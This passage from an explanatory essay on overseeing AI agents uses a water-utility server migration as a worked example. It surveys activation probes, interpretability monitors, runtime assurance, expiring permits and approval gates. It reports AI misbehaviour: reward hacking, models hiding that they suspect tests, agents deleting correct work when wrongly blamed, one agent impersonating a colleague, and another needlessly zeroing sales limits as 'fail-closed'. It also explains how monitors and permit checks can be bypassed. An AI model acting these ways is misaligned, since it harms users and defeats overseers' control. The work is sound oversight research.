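A probe is a small classifier meant to read a fact or belief from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces when it processes text. Results from 2026 differ on how much probes add to asking the model directly.

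*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the two methods on hidden facts in games. Probes did better in four of five cases. The exception was the secret word in the game Chameleon, and the researchers attribute that result to how they built the probe. They also trained a classifier of the same type directly on the visible game information, to test whether the probes were detecting inferences the model had made or had learned to infer the hidden facts themselves. They conclude that the models form accurate beliefs that their statements do not faithfully reflect.

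*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found more support for asking models directly what they believe. It estimated each model's belief from a large number of that model's responses. For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of that full estimate. Weaker models did significantly worse. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) states in the rest of its title that they mostly do not.

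The first two results are compatible because the studies used different standards. The game experiment compared readings with the true state of the game, while *Beliefs and Behavior* tested whether one of a model's answers predicts its other outputs. A human simulator could do well on the second test, since its answers could be consistent with one another and still wrong about the diamond.

#### Signals of cheating

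Goodfire looked for a belief closer to the one the utility needs to detect. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Across three open models and three benchmarks for AI agents, it found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs. This count included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions against instructions, as well as more flagrant cheating.

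The researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find a pattern in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. Probes for the pattern caught cases that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they worked well beyond their training data. But the pattern is associated with concepts such as cheating and avoiding detection, so a planner that treats a frozen dashboard as a normal part of moving servers might not produce it, even though the pumps would be in just as much danger.

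#### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its designers chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

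Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The auditors found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it. That is a large improvement, but even with the tool they failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

The tool also suggested that Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than they said. It found signs of this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, a successful stop drill is weaker evidence that it would stop in a real emergency.

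Nobody can observe the model's underlying beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these readings indirectly by checking whether they changed as expected. They found that making the tests more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion. They also found that descriptions sometimes include invented details. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to detect than false claims about the text, which an auditor can catch by rereading it. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. In May 2026, it considered the tool too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

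#### Detecting unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether an output comes from the model's normal internal processes, so it does not require translating a belief. The model normally predicts a green light because it predicts that the pumps have a controller, so a green-light prediction with a different internal cause would deserve investigation.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines normal behavior by a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. For the utility, these might be small migrations that engineers followed from start to finish. A detector could then flag a harmless plan just because it is larger than any in the set. If one of the trusted examples included a frozen screen that nobody noticed, the detector might treat frozen screens as normal.

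Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some discriminated well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but probably need further advances for high-stakes ones.

Like the error rates of model judges, these results come from fixed examples, so they don't account for the pressure that a planner creates. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommended better benchmarks and, as a separate line of work, training a policy (a system that chooses actions).

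### The state of the tools in December 2026

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

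Part of the reason is a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team is also more concerned than before that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey considers it more urgent as a result to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.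 It says the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

Until those limits are better understood, the utility can use such a tool to object to a plan but not to approve one. If the tool's output suggests that the agent expects a frozen screen, engineers can check the pumps directly. If the tool reports nothing unusual before step 6, they still need to restore the backup before the agent deletes the old database.

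## Checkable substitutes

Restoring the backup before step 6 replaces one question with another. Nobody can see whether the backup is sound, but an engineer can see whether a restored copy runs and matches the original. Call the wanted predicate W, the checkable one C, and everything else that has to be true A. The substitution is valid if

C ∧ A → W

The checker tests C at every step, but nobody tests A that often, so the utility should at least write A down. For the backup, A is the assumption that the comparison covered every table and that nothing has damaged the copy since. The main drawback of a substitute is that C also excludes many harmless states, such as one where the backup is sound but nobody has restored it.

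### Keeping a way back

It is hard to compute the set of states from which harm is still avoidable for a whole water system. It is easier to keep one concrete plan that avoids the harm. Control engineers do this with the simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller runs the machine, a monitor checks for danger, and a simple backup controller takes over when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

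The monitor has to look further than the next state, because a machine with momentum can be safe now and already beyond rescue. The original design therefore needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
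2. A second controller extends it into a sequence that should end in safety.
3. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the machine.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, the module stores it. Otherwise it keeps the sequence it already had.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

A command sequence is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model allows, each state it passes through is acceptable and the state stays acceptable when the machine repeats the last command forever. The invariant is that the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. It holds at the start if the first sequence is permanently safe. Each step preserves it, because the module replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one, and once the first command has run, the remaining commands are still permanently safe. The invariant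 holds even if either controller is wrong. Because the fixed commands must work under every allowed disturbance, success no longer depends on a lucky guess, as it did with the stop box.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a checker then needs to examine the main controller only about two steps ahead. The checker still has to follow the backup sequence to its end.

The tank in step 4 must stay at least 30 per cent full while customers draw up to 5 per cent of its capacity a minute. Suppose the switch leaves the pumps off for four minutes, and the old servers need up to three minutes to take back control of them. Customers could draw up to 15 per cent in those three minutes, so the state is recoverable while the tank is at least 45 per cent full. A checker that reads the level once a minute must allow for another minute of demand, so it lets the switch continue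 only if the tank is at least 50 per cent full.

If the tank starts at 60 per cent and demand is at its highest, the level is 45 per cent after three minutes. The checker reverses the switch, even though it would have ended safely at 40 per cent, because the checker accepts only the old servers as a safe end state. With demand at 2 per cent a minute, the same switch finishes. Starting at 65 per cent guarantees that the switch finishes.

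Mehmood and colleagues tried the design on simulated F-16s that neural networks steered away from collisions. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the module also led to smaller detours than the networks did, letting the aircraft pass at 1,600 feet instead of keeping them 5,342 feet apart.

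The proof assumes an accurate model with bounded disturbances, and it requires a last command that stays safe forever. Having the old servers run the pumps meets that requirement only while those servers exist and their licences are valid.

### Permission that runs out

A stop command works only if it arrives, but an agent with time-limited permission stops unless somebody renews that permission. Suppose the pump controllers, the database and the mail server accept the agent's commands only with a permit that expires after ten minutes, and only the on-call engineer can renew it. If the engineer's credential breaks or the network fails, the agent loses its powers within ten minutes without anyone sending a signal. The fault also becomes visible, whereas a broken stop channel can produce normal logs for months.

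The same rule covers the second copy of the agent, even if nobody knows about it, as long as that copy also needs a permit. A copy on an outside server may keep running, but it cannot move the utility's valves. This holds only if no route to the equipment bypasses the permit check and the agent cannot renew its own permit, and neither condition is checked.

A one-minute permit would meet the strict deadline for a halt, but the engineer would have to renew it 480 times in an eight-hour shift, compared with 48 times for a ten-minute permit. A script could renew it, but if it did so unconditionally, the permission would again be unlimited. Each lost connection also halts the agent, perhaps halfway through step 4, so this substitute is safe only when combined with a way to undo partly completed work.

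The 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI suggests the same arrangement for whole systems, which would shut down or enter a safe mode after a fixed period unless somebody verified them again. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single approvals, using a system between an agent and its tools in which each approval covers one action, one destination and one period. Restarts are a weak point, so restoring a saved agent must not restore its old permits. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists the return of used-up authority among the failures to expect.

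### Test results that expire

An agent can delete a database in much less than ten minutes, so the utility also wants a stop command that works. A passed test is evidence that it does, but at the failure rate assumed earlier, the result is too old to rely on after about nineteen hours. The utility could let each result expire after twelve hours, or sooner if anyone changes the credentials, servers or network involved.

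"The last passed test is less than twelve hours old" is not inductive, because waiting makes it false. A conditional version, "if the agent holds a permit, the last passed test is less than twelve hours old", can be inductive. The permit service never issues a permit that outlasts the test result, and it withdraws the permit if something cancels the result early, so the agent no longer holds a permit by the time the second half of the conditional becomes false. The same construction works for any evidence that ages.

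The test leaves unchecked whether the channel still works and whether an agent that stops in a drill would also stop in an emergency.

### Saving state and holding effects back

Before the agent overwrites or deletes something, a program can save the old version. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, makes this one of four principles for agent design. He concedes that it cannot guarantee reversing effects outside the system, such as sent emails, and recommends human approval for those. Zhai and colleagues similarly say that a program can always roll back the agent's own context and beliefs but can roll back the world only in part.

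Restoring an earlier state may not help, even within the system. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In one example, taken from a released run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name. A restored agent can also repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

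Some designs prepare compensating actions for effects that have left the system, then run those actions in reverse order after a failure. Kang and colleagues object that people can audit such a recovery only afterward. Of the 435 works coded for *Always-On Agents*, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

*Cordon* delays the effects instead. The agent works on a separate copy of its files, and its messages wait in an outbox until a program has checked the task as a whole. Checking the whole task catches problems that no single call reveals. For example, an agent may leak a secret key through calls that are each reasonable, by reading logs that contain the key, summarising them and posting the summary to a chat channel.

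Chen and colleagues tested *Cordon* on 45 risky workflows. It intercepted the risky effect in all of them, while a set of methods modelled on existing defences intercepted it in 14. The workflows contained the kinds of violation that *Cordon* is built to detect, so the result shows that the mechanism works but is weaker evidence of how often it would catch unforeseen problems. The guarantee covers only effects that the software can observe. Delaying the email in step 5 lets somebody examine the finished text while they can still refuse to send it, though the email remains irreversible once sent.

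### Staying where the model is good

The last substitute confines the plan to conditions that engineers understand. For the pumps, these might be a tank between 45 and 80 per cent full, demand of at most 5 per cent a minute, and a dozen listed commands. If a reading leaves its range, the backup takes over. Whatever engineers prove about the model then holds for the real pumps, if the model is sound under those conditions.

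A simple model can be good enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned in simulation to beat most human players. Nobody has proved a bound on the error from this simplification, but a run-time monitor could detect a large error.

The unchecked assumption is that the system is inside the region in every way that matters, including ways nobody measures. For example, all the gauges can be in range while the fire service loses its hydrant data.

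### A complete invariant for the migration

The invariant combines these pieces by requiring the migration to always be either *working* or *parked*. It is working when the agent holds a permit and all the clauses below are true. It is parked when no permit is live and the pumps are following a stored plan that is safe forever.

| Clause | Evidence | How long it stays valid | Unchecked assumption |
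|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equipment and software obey the agent, and any program it starts, only with a permit from the engineer | The permit's time stamp | Ten minutes | No route bypasses the permit check |
| 2. The engineer's current credential can stop the agent within a minute | A passed stop test | Twelve hours, or until a credential, server or network changes | The channel has not failed since, and the agent stops as the test process did |
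| 3. A stored plan can return the pumps to a working controller before the tank falls below 30 per cent | A rehearsal, a tank reading and a calculation | The rehearsal until the equipment changes, the reading for one minute | Demand stays within the limit and the backup controller starts |
| 4. The agent can delete or overwrite data only if a matching copy exists outside its control | A trial restoration and a comparison | Until the data or an encryption key changes | The comparison covers everything that matters |
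| 5. No message or readable data leaves the utility without a named person's approval | An approval tied to the exact content and recipients | One sending, within an hour | The approver read it and knew enough to judge it |
| 6. Every command is on the list and every reading is in the modelled range | The command list and the gauges | Until the next reading | Nothing outside the list and the gauges matters |

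A checker that applies these clauses lets little of the original plan through unchanged.

| Step | Checker's answer | What has to change | Person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the database | Permits it on a condition | Encrypt the copy so that the data centre's staff cannot read it | None |
| 2. Start the new servers | Permits it on a condition | Install the permit check on them first, then repeat the stop test | The engineer, for the test |
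| 3. Replace the credentials | Refuses it | Reorder: issue the new credential, test it, and only then cancel the old one | The engineer |
| 4. Switch control of the pumps | Refuses it | Make the old servers resume control when commands cease, rehearse this, and wait for enough water | The site operator, for the rehearsal |
| 5. Email customers | Waits | Nothing, if the text is right | Somebody who knows the correct emergency number |
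| 6. Delete the old database | Refuses it | Restore and compare the backup after steps 3 and 4, and set up another way back | The engineer, to confirm the comparison |

The restoration has to come after step 3 because changing the credentials might destroy the key to the backup. It also has to come after step 4, when the old database stops changing, so that a comparison stays valid. Step 6 also conflicts with clause 3 if the old servers need the old database to run the pumps. The utility must first rehearse a return to some other controller, such as a second server at the new site.

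#### The three conditions

The invariant holds at the start because the migration begins parked, with no permit and the old servers running the pumps. The engineers can see that the pumps are running, but they have to assume the old servers will keep working. The first permit requires all six clauses, so a stop test and a rehearsal come before step 1.

Within the model, the invariant is inductive. Permitted steps preserve it because the checker permits a command only if the clauses will still hold afterwards. If everybody waits, the permit expires no later than the evidence does, and clause 3 guarantees that the pumps can follow the stored plan. The migration is then parked, and it stays parked if everybody keeps waiting. The engineer can issue a new permit only with fresh evidence.

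In the real system, the steps would also have to preserve the assumptions in the last column, and no program checks whether they do. Step 2 could open a maintenance port that bypasses the permit check while the evidence for all six clauses still looked good. Before each step, somebody should identify the assumptions it could break and retest them.

That leaves the third condition, safety. If the assumptions hold, the engineer can halt the agent within a minute by sending a command or within ten minutes by doing nothing. The agent cannot delete the last copy of the data, drain the tank or send a message that nobody approved. But an approved email may still contain a wrong number, and the fire service may still lose its readings. The condition therefore holds only if "safe" means the absence of the harms on this list. (A gradual loss of trained staff would need another clause, with a limit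 measured from a fixed date.)

### Measured effects of holding back irreversible actions

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate like clause 4 on agents wrongly blamed for a fault. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent's work was correct, but the agent could not access the facts that would prove it. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that the site needed the certificate and that no replacement existed, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5 to 60 per cent of runs.

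The gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new evidence that somebody could check in the workspace, or until a user confirmed the action a second time. Mao and colleagues tried it with two models in four agent programs, and the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 11.9 per cent. The share fell to 10.8 per cent with a version that acted only when the recent record showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence.

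A written instruction to require such evidence, with no gate to enforce it, reduced damage to 13.2 per cent of runs. That is nearly as good as the gate on average, but it depends on the model following the instruction. With GPT-5.6-Sol in the coding program Codex, damage remained in 31.7 per cent of runs under the instruction and 16.7 per cent under the gate.

Every accusation in these tests was false, so a gate that refused all changes would have looked perfect. The 72 per cent measures the benefit of refusing changes but not the harm of blocking justified corrections. Kang and colleagues tested a program that blocked returns customers were entitled to, which suggests that this harm can be considerable.

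Stopping can itself cause damage. In another of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol had correctly entered limits on how many rugs and pans a shop could sell. It later treated the figures as uncertain, could not check them against the warehouse system, and set both limits to zero. This change, which it recorded as "fail-closed", blocked most valid sales. A rule that treats stopping as always safe would have allowed the change, and would also allow an agent to stop the pumps.

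### Refused plans and unread approvals

The migration's invariant stays true forever if nobody issues a permit. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that goals of this kind prevent bad outcomes but do not ensure progress. Mehmood and colleagues accordingly prove a second theorem about their design, which states that the main controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves a way back, the second controller finds a way back whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

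The theorem also helps explain refusals. A checker may refuse a command because no way back exists, because one exists but nobody found it, or because the checker could not verify the one that was found. Only the first reason counts against the plan. If most of the utility's refusals happen for the other two reasons, better search or a better model would let the checker approve more good plans without lowering the standard.

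Approvals take time and attention. In the experiment with *Cordon*, approving every request raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds (22.7 per cent). Scores on two sets of ordinary tasks did not fall. The experiment counted approvals but did not test whether a person would have read the requests. All 45 workflows in the timing test were risky, so an approver who always says yes gives up most of the protection.

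Suppose a gate sends a reviewer 200 approval requests a day, one of them for a harmful action, and each takes two minutes to read. Reading them all takes almost seven hours. A reviewer who reads every tenth request and approves the rest spends forty minutes and misses the harmful one on about nine days in ten. If the gate stops sending requests for actions that can be reliably undone, and 20 requests remain, the reviewer can read them all in the same forty minutes.

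The utility can also test whether approvers read requests by planting some that anyone who read them would refuse, and making sure that approving one has no effect. Someone who approves 15 per cent of requests without reading them has about a 4 per cent chance of refusing all of 20 planted ones. A perfect score is therefore evidence that the approver reads the requests, although it does not show that they would notice a subtler error.

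Renewals are more likely than approvals to become automatic. An engineer who renews without looking can still halt the agent, but may not notice a reason to. If the engineer falls asleep, the agent stops because the renewals stop.

### When the new assumption is easier to test

Every substitute still leaves some assumptions about the unobserved part in the last column of the table, because no check can distinguish two states that produce the same evidence. But a substitute can reduce the number of assumptions. The original simplex design depends on a model and on a backup controller proved safe in advance. The black-box version depends only on the model, but it needs more computation at runtime.

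Replacing one assumption with another helps the utility if it can safely try to make the new one fail. For example, a team can test a permit check by sending hundreds of commands with expired permits by different routes, using only commands that would switch on a lamp if accepted. The team may still overlook a route, but it can repeat the test as often as it likes, whereas "the engineer can stop the agent in an emergency" is hard to test without an emergency. Every later plan also uses the same permit check, so the testing remains useful when the plan changes.

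A checkable substitute also helps less when the planner can influence the assumption it relies on. Clause 5 therefore gains less than clause 3, because the way the planner writes the email affects whether an approver finds it convincing, while the planner's choice of draft has little effect on customers' demand for water.

Some assumptions are easy to test, and errors in them persist only because nobody checks. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An independent check of the unused evidence could have caught many of these errors without any new sensor.

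Clause 6 helps very little, because "nothing outside the list and the gauges matters" is about as hard to establish as "no irreversible harm", and readings from the listed gauges give no evidence either way. The utility can still ask the people who depend on its systems what they use, and the fire service could mention its connection before step 6 cuts it off.
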